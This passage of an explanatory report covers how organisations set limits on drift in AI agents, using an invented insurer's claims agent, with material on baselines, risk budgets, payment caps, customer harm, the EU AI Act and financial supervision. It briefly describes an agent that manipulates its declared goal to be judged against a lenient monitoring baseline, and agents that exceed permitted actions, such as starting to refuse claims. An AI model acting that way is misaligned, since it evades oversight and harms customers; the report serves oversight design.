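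The cost of approving a new model depends mainly on whether the supplier gives notice. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers before it retires a model. *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum relaying a company email about retirements over the following three to six months, lists several models dated March 2025 among those due to close on 23 July 2026. Another thread, *Clarification needed*, gives 11 December 2026 as the closing date for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. Those versions close about 16 months after the date in their names. A firm that requests a dated version can therefore postpone a change of model, but will have to approve a replacement every year or so.

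With a few months' notice, the insurer could test the replacement on copies of real claims while the old version kept working, and switch only after approving it. This would serve the purpose of the rule without a suspension. The insurer should not leave the tests until the last week, because if the new version failed after the old one had shut down, it would have no approved model.

Unannounced changes are harder to handle, because the version name that Narayanan and Nagaraj tell organisations to check may stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues flagged an average of 0.86 suspected changes per address per year, and 2.2 at the supplier with the highest rate. If the hypothetical insurer stopped its agent for three days after each one, it would lose between about three and seven working days a year. That would be excessive, because the probe can detect changes too small to affect a claim. The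 insurer would lose much less time if it reran the set of old claims straight after an alert and suspended the agent only if the results fell outside the approved range. The risk is that the agent would keep working for the hours the rerun took.

### Comparing behaviour within the same goal

An organisation may also change the work it gives an agent. If the invented insurer asked its agent to chase missing documents as well as decide claims, the agent would send more emails and make fewer payments per task. Comparing this with the agent's overall past behaviour would show drift, even though the agent was only following instructions.

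*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework developed largely at the bank Barclays, keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. The baseline records how often the agent uses each tool and takes each kind of step, and in what order. The system compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the same goal using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows the more they differ. For quantities such as response time, it uses a statistical test of whether recent and past values come from the same distribution. A new goal has no history, so the system uses a similar goal's baseline if it can, and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds.

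The method depends on knowing which goal the agent is pursuing, and in *MI9* the agent itself declares changes of goal. An agent that had begun to favour quick settlements could declare quick settlement as its new goal and be measured against a more lenient baseline. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues' system adopts a new baseline only if the declared goal fits both the agent's behaviour and outside context, and it monitors for manipulation in the meantime. The behaviour check is weak protection, because an agent that consistently settled claims too quickly would pass it. Most of the protection comes from the outside context, such as a work order from the claims department. The insurer could avoid relying on the agent's word by taking the goal from its own case system, which records whether a task is a claim or a missing document.

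How finely an organisation divides goals also matters. Under one broad goal, a shift from simple claims to difficult ones would still look like drift, but with dozens of narrow goals, each baseline would rest on very few cases. Wang and colleagues do not show how well their drift detection would work in practice. They report that *MI9* detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, but a language model wrote the scenarios and the agents' logs, and the figure covers all the framework's mechanisms rather than drift detection alone.

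### How a moving baseline hides drift

*MI9* adapts its thresholds to the agent's past variation, and many organisations update their baselines regularly so that old figures do not cause false alarms. Updating becomes dangerous when the organisation discards the original, for the same reason as comparing each month only with the last. Suppose the invented insurer resets its baseline every quarter and tolerates a 10% rise in the error rate each time. If the rate rises by exactly that much, it is multiplied by 1.1 each quarter:

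1% × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.46%.

| Invented insurer | Error rate | Wrong payments a month | Rise since last quarter | Rise since approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1.00% | 100 | – | – |
| Quarter 1 | 1.10% | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Quarter 2 | 1.21% | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Quarter 3 | 1.33% | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Quarter 4 | 1.46% | 146 | 10% | 46% |

No quarter sets off an alarm. If each quarter's error rate held throughout that quarter, the agent would make about 330 more wrong payments over the year than at the approved rate, costing about €133,000. If the error rate kept rising at the same pace, it would more than double within two years.

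The remedy is to keep the original baseline unchanged beside the current one. The current baseline helps staff notice sudden changes, and the original shows the accumulated change, which is easier to detect because it is larger. In a quarterly audit of 1,500 files, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.1% would add only one or two errors to the expected 15, too few to distinguish from chance. If the rate kept rising at this pace, auditors would expect about 22 errors by the fourth quarter. That could still be chance in a single quarter, but it would be a good reason to look further.

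An organisation may eventually need to replace the original. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a "bridge test", which compares the new reference version of the agent directly with the old one on fresh cases. The organisation accepts the replacement only if it can be confident that any decline is within a tolerance fixed in advance. The total decline since the first approval can then be no greater than

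current tolerance + the sum of the tolerances for all earlier replacements.

This makes the total visible, but the insurer would still need to limit it. If the insurer allowed an increase of 0.1 percentage points at each of four replacements and another 0.1 for the current version, the error rate could reach 1.5%, slightly worse than in the table.

The test also needs a very large sample to detect small declines. With Lonkar's formula, narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about six million test claims, as many as the insurer handles in 50 years, before allowing for mistakes by whoever marks the answers. Methods designed for rare errors need far fewer, but still many more than 500 files a month. Lonkar has tested the proposal only in a statistical simulation.

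A fixed baseline becomes harder to use when the work changes, and Lonkar's bound holds only while the measure and the mix of cases stay the same. A change in the mix is fairly easy to correct. In the stormy autumn, the invented insurer could weight the current referral rates for roof claims and other claims by each type's original share of claims, which would bring the overall rate back from 8% to 6%. If a court ruling changed which claims the insurer must pay, staff would have to mark the old test claims again under the new law. A new kind of claim has no original behaviour to compare with, so the insurer would need to approve a separate baseline for it and keep the old one for everything else.

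These corrections would be impossible if the insurer kept only the original percentages. It also needs to store the test claims, the agent's decisions on them and the reasons staff gave for marking each decision right or wrong, because nobody can run the original model again once the supplier has withdrawn it.

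## Setting limits on risk exposure and on harm to people affected

Suppose audits show that the hypothetical insurer's agent now wrongly pays 1.3% of claims, up from the approved 1%. To decide whether that is too much, the insurer has to derive a limit from its risk appetite, the amount it is willing to lose. Simple arithmetic is enough to set this limit for the insurer's own losses. Harm to customers needs separate limits, because much of it never appears in the insurer's accounts as a loss.

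### From an acceptable loss to an error rate

At approval, the invented agent's expected monthly loss was

10,000 claims × 1% × €400 = €40,000.

Suppose the insurer is willing to lose up to €60,000 a month. Dividing that sum by the number of claims and the cost per error gives the highest acceptable error rate:

€60,000 ÷ (10,000 × €400) = 1.5%.

An error rate of 1.3% would cost €52,000 a month, which is within the €60,000 limit. But if the average wrong payment rises to €480, the limit allows an error rate of only 1.25%. An agent at 1.3% would then be over the limit without making any more mistakes. The insurer should therefore fix its limit in euros and recalculate the permitted error rate whenever the number of claims or the average payment changes.

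The €60,000 limit is a judgement, but the insurer can inform it by estimating losses without the agent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method for authorising AI systems, measures loss against a stated alternative. If the invented insurer's staff used to wrongly pay 0.8% of claims, their errors would have cost €32,000 a month at the same volume. The agent's errors would cost €8,000 a month more at its approved error rate and €28,000 more at its limit. Whoever sets the limit could compare the €28,000 with what the agent saves in staff time and delay.

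*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of safety policies from the companies that build the most advanced AI models, found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability or documented a process for setting it. These policies mostly concern catastrophes, whose probability is very hard to estimate, whereas an insurer with years of claims records has much better data.

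### More exposure at the same accuracy

An agent can become much more costly without becoming less accurate. In the table, the invented agent wrongly pays 1% of claims throughout.

| Change at the invented insurer | Claims a month | Average wrong payment | Expected monthly loss | Error rate that would cost €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | €400 | €40,000 | 1.5% |
| Larger sums | 10,000 | €480 | €48,000 | 1.25% |
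| More claims | 15,000 | €400 | €60,000 | 1% |
| Wider permissions | 10,500 | €524 | €55,000 | 1.09% |

In the last row, the insurer lets the agent decide an extra 500 claims a month that average €3,000. The number of claims rises by 5%, but the expected loss rises by more than a third. The error rate is the same in every row, so a chart of it would stay flat.

Higher volume also weakens human checks, because reviewers can read only so many files. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, works through a synthetic refund service in which 1% of cases would lead to a bad payment of $200 and the company accepts losses of $300,000 a year. A pilot with 300 cases a day has an expected loss of $219,000, so it needs no checks to stay within the limit. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, the expected loss is $1.2 million. The share of bad payments that the company must then stop in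 advance is

1 − acceptable loss ÷ expected loss = 1 − $300,000 ÷ $1,200,120 ≈ 75%.

The company's reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the bad payments among them. In the pilot they could read every case, but at the planned volume they would read just over a third of cases and catch 31% of all bad payments. A successful pilot would therefore be weak evidence that the checks were adequate for the full service.

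By the same formula, if the invented insurer's volume doubled to 20,000 claims a month, its expected loss would be €80,000 and it would have to stop a quarter of wrong payments before the money went out. An audit after payment can't stop them. It may help recover some of the money, but Srivastava counts recovery separately because the payment has already left the account.

### Caps on single actions and on totals

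An average can also hide rare, very large losses. The invented agent's 100 wrong payments of €400 cost €40,000 a month. An agent that made one wrong payment of €400,000 every ten months would have the same expected monthly loss, but an audit would find nothing wrong in most months. For this reason, Srivastava's *R-BED* also requires an estimate of "stressed loss", the loss in a specified severe but plausible scenario, for systems that could do serious harm. The organisation must ask whether it could withstand that loss, however unlikely it seems.

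Tests alone can't rule out rare errors. Even if an agent made no severe errors in 2,995 independent trials, the organisation could only be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. For the invented agent, that could still mean almost ten severe errors a month. A cap in the payment system gives firmer protection. If the system blocks any payment above €1,000, no single wrong payment can cost more than that, whatever the agent decides.

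The cap has to be one that nobody can dismiss in passing, as a human trader's error at Citigroup showed. In May 2022 the trader meant to sell shares worth US$58 million but entered an order for US$444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but it still sold about US$1.4 billion of shares, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *final notice from boe and pra to citigroup global markets limited* records 711 alerts, of which only 65 were hard blocks. Users could easily click through the rest. The system had no hard block on an order's total value, although the bank's equivalent desk in New York had one. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

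AI agents can make the same kind of mistake. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an AI trading agent that sent a stranger 1,000 times as many tokens as intended, worth about $250,000 at the time. A modest cap on each transfer would have prevented a loss of that kind.

Caps on single actions don't limit the total. With a cap of €1,000 per claim and 500 claims a day, the invented agent could pay out €500,000 a day, although it normally pays no more than about €200,000. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 per order, and their organisation was willing to risk up to $250,000 in a trading day. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the combined exposure averaged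 2.4 times the daily limit. With 1,000 agents and the same daily limit, it was 48 times the limit.

In the simulation, a shared account solved the problem by reserving a cautious estimate of each order's loss before approving the order, and refusing any order that would have exceeded the total limit. Halting all purchases once losses had reached the limit worked less well. Losses exceeded the limit by 3% when they were reported instantly, and reached 2.2 times the limit when reporting was delayed. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a similar advance charge for each action, drawn from a reserve that shrinks as the agent acts.

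The shared account blocked most purchases during the rush, including many worthwhile ones. It also relied on realistic estimates of loss, which Mohammadi considers the main unsolved problem. If the hypothetical insurer capped its agent's payments at €300,000 a day, the cap might delay honest claims after a major storm until someone raised it. A second cap on payments to any one bank account would be less disruptive, and it would catch a repair shop that sent in dozens of small false invoices.

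### A budget for violations

The limits so far say how much loss is acceptable, but an agent that refused to do anything would satisfy all of them. Kaptein and colleagues therefore combine a limit with a measure of usefulness. Their objective is to

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v] ≤ B.

Here u is the value of a task, v is the probability that the task ends in a violation of the organisation's policies, and B is the risk budget. E is the expected value, and the sums cover all tasks by all of the organisation's agents. Blocking every task would reduce both the expected violations and the value to zero.

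Software has to estimate v while the agent works. Each policy gives the agent's proposed next step a score from 0 to 1, and the software combines the scores. If two policies give scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. The combined score at the task's last step counts towards the budget.

For the invented insurer, a limit of 150 wrong payments a month equals a limit of €60,000 if the average wrong payment is €400. If the average were €480, 150 wrong payments would cost €72,000. The basic formula counts a €50 wrong payment the same as a €1,000 one, but Kaptein and colleagues note that an organisation could easily include the cost of each violation. An insurer whose payments vary widely should include it.

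The harder problem is that the scores may not be real probabilities. A score is calibrated if, among many steps that receive a score of 0.7, about 70% turn out to be violations. Suppose the invented insurer's software gives 300 claims a month a score of 0.5 and all others zero, so the scores add up to 150, exactly the budget. If 80% of those 300 claims are wrongly paid, the insurer has 240 wrong payments and loses €96,000. If only 20% are, it has 60 wrong payments and may be turning away useful work unnecessarily.

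Kaptein and colleagues call calibration their central open problem. Calibration requires many reliably judged records of agents' work, which are still scarce. *VIGIL* (2026), a study of software that detects violations, used 152 agent runs, of which 72 contained a violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that a method for guaranteeing few missed violations can block every action when it has too few known violations to learn from. Even the Kyvvu software that Kaptein and colleagues describe treats its scores as signs of severity rather than probabilities. Two of the three researchers work at Kyvvu.

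The hypothetical insurer can still use the budget without calibrated scores. Its auditors check 500 random claims a month, so it can estimate the total number of wrong payments by multiplying the number they find by 20. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on the software's judgement. The insurer needs calibrated scores only if it wants software to decide which claims to stop before payment. The audited files could supply some of the labelled records for this, but slowly, because the audits find only five wrong payments a month.

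### Measuring harm to customers

None of these limits protects a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. If the claim is worth €400, the customer loses €400 and the insurer's accounts look €400 better. An insurer that tracked only its own losses could mistake a rise in wrongful refusals for an improvement.

Srivastava keeps a separate category for harm caused by a system that works exactly as intended, because tests for errors can't find it. The invented agent causes this kind of harm when its requests for extra documents make postal customers wait three weeks while others wait three days. If postal customers are a tenth of all customers, the average wait is only 4.8 days, so a five-day limit on the average would miss the problem, but a limit on the share of customers who wait more than two weeks would reveal it.

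Averages can also hide differences in wrongful decisions. Suppose that, apart from its wrong payments, the invented agent wrongly refuses or underpays 1% of claims. It then gets worse at handling claims filed by post and better at those filed online. Of the customers it wrongs, one in 20 who filed by post complains, compared with one in ten who filed online.

| Invented insurer, per month | Claims | Wronged customers before | Wronged customers after | Complaints before | Complaints after |
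|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by post | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Filed online | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 60 (0.67%) | 9 | 6 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 9.5 | 8 |

Before the change, postal and online customers faced the same risk of a wrongful decision. Postal customers are now six times as likely as online customers to receive one, even though the overall rate is still 1% and complaints have fallen.

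The complaint rates in the table are invented, but real complaints probably undercount harm. To complain, a customer has to suspect that the decision was wrong, know how to challenge it and think the money is worth the effort. Someone who receives a confidently worded letter citing an exclusion in the policy may believe it. People who struggle with forms or with the language are probably less likely to complain and more likely to be wronged. A sudden rise in complaints is still worth investigating, but a low number is weak evidence that customers are being treated well.

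Counting reversed decisions has a similar weakness if the insurer includes only successful appeals, because a fall might mean better decisions or just fewer appeals. An insurer can avoid this by having staff check refusals that nobody has challenged. The insurer Allianz uses AI agents in Australia to process claims for spoiled food, mostly for no more than 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, experienced claims handlers examine every potential rejection, and managers compare the system's outputs with the eventual outcomes. Those checks would show how often the agents wrongly propose a refusal, whether or not customers complain. This is the company's own description, and it gives no reversal rate.

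The insurer also has to choose a limit for differences between groups. A limit on the ratio of their error rates alone can raise a false alarm. If the error rate for online claims falls to 0.4% and the postal rate stays at 1%, the ratio rises to 2.5 although nobody is worse off. But with only a 2% ceiling for every group, the postal rate could nearly double to 1.9% without breaching the limit, even as the online rate fell. The invented insurer could set the 2% ceiling as its limit and investigate whenever one group's rate is more than twice another's. In the table, postal claims fail both tests.

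The insurer can make these comparisons only for groups it can identify. It knows who filed by post, but it may not know who has a disability or reads the language poorly. As with roof claims, a random audit would include too few postal claims to show much. The insurer could audit a larger share of postal claims than of other claims, then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

### Who should help set the limits

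*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that each specialist department set the limit for its own kind of risk: finance for monetary losses, the privacy or security office for exposed data, and compliance for broken rules. Only a risk committee or the board could decide to accept more exposed data in return for smaller losses.

This arrangement leaves out the people harmed. The invented insurer's head of claims owns the agent and benefits when it works faster, so that person shouldn't decide alone how many customers it may wrongly refuse. For systems that could do serious harm, Srivastava requires the approver to be independent of both the system's business owner and the people who evaluated it. That removes one conflict of interest, but an independent executive may still know little about how a refused claim affects a household. A refused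 €400 claim could be a nuisance for one customer and leave another without heating for a month.

Staff who handle appeals and customers who have been through one would know more about this. A consumer organisation could speak for people who never appeal. These representatives may not be typical of the customers they speak for, and they don't have to pay for additional checks. It therefore seems sensible for them to advise on the limits and for the board to decide, explaining in writing whenever it rejects their advice.

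### Whether harm to people may be traded against business value

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says the acceptable failure rate depends on context. An organisation may tolerate more failures where the harm is minor, but needs stronger controls where the stakes are high. It must weigh the cost of those controls against the risk. Kaptein and colleagues' budget permits a similar trade-off, since any violations within B are acceptable if they let the agents do more useful work.

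The case for trading expected losses against gains is strongest when an organisation risks only its own money, because a fixed limit can be expensive. In Srivastava's refund example, the most valuable design uses automated checks and passes doubtful cases to staff. It is worth about $2.01 million a year after expected losses of $333,000, but those losses exceed the $300,000 limit. Reducing the volume to 1,400 cases a day lowers expected losses to $284,000 and the design's value to $1.71 million. The company is therefore about $298,000 a year worse off, even after counting the $49,000 reduction in losses. The averages alone don't justify this, but the company might have good reasons to accept it, for instance if it distrusted its estimates or couldn't survive a bad year.

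That reasoning doesn't carry over to customers. Suppose the change in how the invented agent treats postal claims saves the insurer €50,000 a month in staff time but wrongs 30 more postal customers, who lose €400 each, or €12,000 in total. The savings are larger than the losses, and the insurer gains even more because it keeps the €12,000. But the postal customers receive none of the savings, and wronging fewer online customers doesn't compensate them either. With large enough savings, the same calculation could justify almost any harm to a small group.

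For this reason, some proposals do not allow certain harms to be traded for benefits. Srivastava does not let business benefit override an absolute prohibition, or let non-financial harms be priced and added to financial ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* similarly allows the board, the legal department or a regulator to set hard limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. Allianz says it excludes some uses of AI, such as recognising employees' emotions to assess them, regardless of any gain in efficiency. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI risk continually, adds that an organisation must check whether a use is permitted, a question the law may settle, before giving it a risk budget.

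Fixed limits can conflict with one another. If the hypothetical insurer sends every proposed refusal to staff, fewer customers will be wrongly refused but more will wait. It also can't promise that no customer will ever be wronged, because its staff make mistakes too. The insurer can ban an action outright if software can block it, such as refusing a claim without a staff member's approval, but it needs a limit above zero for errors that nobody can eliminate.

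The 2% ceiling for each group is one way to combine the two approaches. The insurer could weigh a slightly higher error rate against faster decisions or lower costs as long as each group stayed below the ceiling. Above it, no saving would justify continuing, so the postal customers' 4% would be unacceptable even if the change saved €500,000 a month. Choosing 2% instead of 1.5% still trades harm against cost, but the insurer would make that choice before it knew how much money a breach would save, and with advice from people who might be harmed.

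## Setting limits on changes in legal and policy compliance

An organisation can't decide how much of the law to obey in the way it decides how much money it is willing to lose, so the hypothetical insurer can't use its loss limit of €60,000 a month to set limits on compliance. The kind of limit it needs depends on whether the change affects how often the agent breaks a rule, which rules apply to the agent's work, or the insurer's ability to show that it complies.

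### Rate limits and first-occurrence triggers

Suppose the invented insurer's own rules require the agent to record a reason for every decision. At approval, 0.4% of claims lacked one, or 40 a month. One more missing record means very little because the agent always missed a few, so a limit on the rate suits this rule. If the insurer sets the limit at 1%, or 100 a month, omissions below it are still breaches, and staff should correct each one they find. At the limit, the insurer stops treating them as separate mistakes and asks whether the agent should go on doing this work. The same applies to rules set by statute, since a law that requires reasons for every refusal doesn't exempt 1% of them.

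A rate limit is much less useful when the agent starts doing something that another rule covers. Suppose an agent that used to draft letters for staff begins answering customers' messages itself. Since 2 August 2026, users must be told when they interact with an AI system under the EU's AI Act, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The insurer's compliance tests might not cover this duty, because it didn't matter while staff sent the letters. A limit of 1% of claims would let the agent answer 100 customers a month before anyone looked. The insurer needs a trigger at the first occurrence, and preferably at the first attempt. Voroshilov's agent, for example, often searched for people it wasn't allowed to contact without then emailing them.

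Evidence of compliance can also go out of date while the agent behaves as before. If the supplier replaces the model, the approval tests no longer cover the model in use. If a court changes what insurers owe for water damage, some of the old test answers are wrong. Either event should prompt a new check the first time it happens. Other changes are gradual. Suppose 2% of claims at approval were of a kind missing from the tests, and a year later 15% are. No single claim marks that change, so a limit on the untested share would work better than waiting for a specific event. The insurer can also set a maximum age for each test, in case it misses an event that made the test obsolete.

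An organisation can choose between a rate limit and a trigger by asking whether the first case might be an ordinary mistake in work the agent is allowed to do. If so, a rate limit usually makes sense, unless the mistake is too serious to tolerate even once. For example, an alarm should go off the first time an agent sends one customer's medical report to another.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

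The AI Act defines which changes to a system require a new assessment, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The invented agent settles claims for things like hail and water damage, so the high-risk duties described below wouldn't bind the insurer as long as the agent kept to that work.

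The agent could still drift into the Act's scope. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) extend the high-risk class to agents that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the insurer also sold health cover, and its claims agent began passing notes about customers' injuries to the software that sets health premiums, the agent might count as high-risk even though it never set a price. The draft guidelines are not binding. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

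The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27, except for one provision on guidelines. Articles 43, 72 and 73, on conformity assessment, monitoring and incidents, still apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. They probably have little effect yet, because the duties discussed here concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed.

For a high-risk agent already in service when the postponed rules start, the Act will apply only if the agent's design changes significantly after that date. The article doesn't specify whether a new language model counts as a significant change. Under the accompanying recital, this exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", which sounds stricter. Suppliers retire old model versions, so a firm relying on the exemption would probably face this question within a year or two.

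### Substantial modifications

The Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a new assessment. Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines it as a change to a system already on the market or in service that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its first conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider is anyone who develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name, including an insurer that builds an agent for its own use.

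The definition doesn't require anyone to have decided on the change, so a supplier's silent update could qualify if it affected compliance. It is less clear whether the definition covers a case where repair shops learn how to word their invoices, because the system stays the same and only its results get worse. Drift alone probably wouldn't alter the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends and describes in its documents. But a provider that noticed its agent doing new work and let it continue would find it harder to argue that it had never intended that work.

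The definition also sets no minimum size for an effect on compliance, so it is unclear whether a rise in wrong decisions from 1% to 1.1% would qualify. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A provider could reasonably treat a lasting fall below its declared accuracy as a change that affects compliance, in which case the law would require the provider to have a threshold but let it choose the value.

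Official guidance may settle some of this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think tank paper from June 2026, says the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists them among planned guidance.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, and providers of other systems do their own assessments. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. It is debatable whether an agent that only stores notes on past work "continues to learn",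 but the answer may not matter much. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, whether or not the system learns.

### Duties of organisations that buy an agent

An organisation that buys a finished agent and uses it is normally a "deployer", with lighter duties than the provider. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, lists three ways a deployer can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A single occurrence of any of these is enough, so a percentage limit would make no sense.

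The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes supplying documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving technical access. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of claims agents therefore have a reason to put this prohibition in every contract. An insurer that let such an agent start pricing health cover could then have a provider's obligations without the vendor's help.

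Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. The article doesn't specify an error rate that gives a deployer reason to act, so a deployer that hasn't chosen one in advance will have to debate it while the agent is still running.

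Providers have their own monitoring duty under Article 72 to collect and review experience from the use of their system, so that they notice when it needs correcting. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the infringement is widespread or the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so a single discriminatory decision by a high-risk system could be enough. Because the deadline starts only when the provider learns of the incident, it does not limit how long detection can take. A provider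 could discover a six-month-old incident and still report it on time.

### Changes agreed beforehand

US medical device regulation already lets a company and its regulator agree on change limits in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI-enabled device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

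The invented insurer could write a similar plan for replacing its language model.

| Part of the plan | Invented insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Move to the supplier's next dated model version. The prompt, tools and permissions stay the same. |
| Method | Run the new version on 1,500 stored claims. It passes with no more than 22 wrong payments, just under the 1.5% limit. Auditors check roof and postal claims separately. |
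| Impact | The new version may word letters differently or refer more claims. Staff read 100 letters and count referrals before the switch. |

Such a plan helps because the insurer sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results or promised a launch date. If the new version makes 25 wrong payments, nobody can decide afterwards that 25 is close enough. A change outside the plan, such as giving the new model access to another payment system, would need its own approval.

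The plan would work less well for drift. A device manufacturer can normally test a new version before releasing it, but a silent update to a rented model reaches customers before anyone has tested it on the 1,500 claims. The plan can at most require the agent to pass the same test once the insurer detects the update.

The FDA also has no financial interest in approving a plan, whereas the insurer would be approving its own plan, and its head of claims might prefer a pass mark of 30.

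### What US and UK financial supervisors expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which covers banks' statistical models and replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. It describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If this reveals material errors, or persistent deviations outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The guidance doesn't suggest values for those thresholds.

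A bank would be mistaken to cite SR 26-2 as the source of its limits for AI agents, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. The agencies call these technologies novel and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

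*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Such a request collects views but doesn't create duties. The bulletin sets no maximum age for a bank's test evidence, and it repeats an earlier clarification that OCC guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

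Some of the guidance's principles would still suit an agent. Under the guidance, a bank that wants to use a model for something new should consider further analysis and review its existing controls, which is also sensible when an agent takes on new work. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to bring about changes. The invented insurer would need this kind of reviewer for its change plan.

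In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not intend to write AI-specific rules. Ropes & Gray (2026) explain that regulated firms must manage AI under existing frameworks and should be able to show how their governance works in practice. Out-of-date evidence is therefore a problem in itself, because tests of an earlier model show little about the agent a firm uses now.

The fullest British discussion of drift in these sources comes from the Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in retail financial services that the FCA launched in January 2026. Its report, published in July, makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board (A&O Shearman, *Report issued by the Mills Review*). According to Freshfields (2026), the review says firms need to move from validating a model at deployment towards live monitoring for drift, degradation and outliers. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into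 AI and retail financial services* explains that this is because AI models update continuously instead of on fixed release cycles, rely on inputs the firm didn't create, and produce probabilistic results.

Freshfields also report that firms will need clear permissions, effective monitoring and auditability, and robust ways of escalating problems. For compliance triggers, the permissions matter most. If the hypothetical insurer lists everything its agent may do, software can flag the first action outside the list. A vague permission to "handle claims" would leave staff arguing about whether the agent had exceeded it.

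The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, are the two regimes most relevant to such an agent. A&O Shearman write that both will stay unchanged, though they expect clarification on how the regimes apply to autonomous AI, and a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026. Insurers may find a study of their own sector more useful. RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA’s 2026 rules affect AI and communications* reports that the FCA will evaluate AI in underwriting, claims and consumer services and publish its findings.

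### When the claims agent begins to refuse claims

Suppose the insurer in the example had approved a narrower agent, which may pay claims or refer them to staff but may not reject them. Each month it pays 9,400 of 10,000 claims and refers the other 600. Then it starts rejecting doubtful claims itself, 20 in the first month.

The usual indicators would barely move. Referrals would fall from 30 a day to about 29, far less than the normal daily variation. The number of wrong payments might even improve. The monthly audit covers one claim in 20, so the chance that it includes at least one of the refusals is

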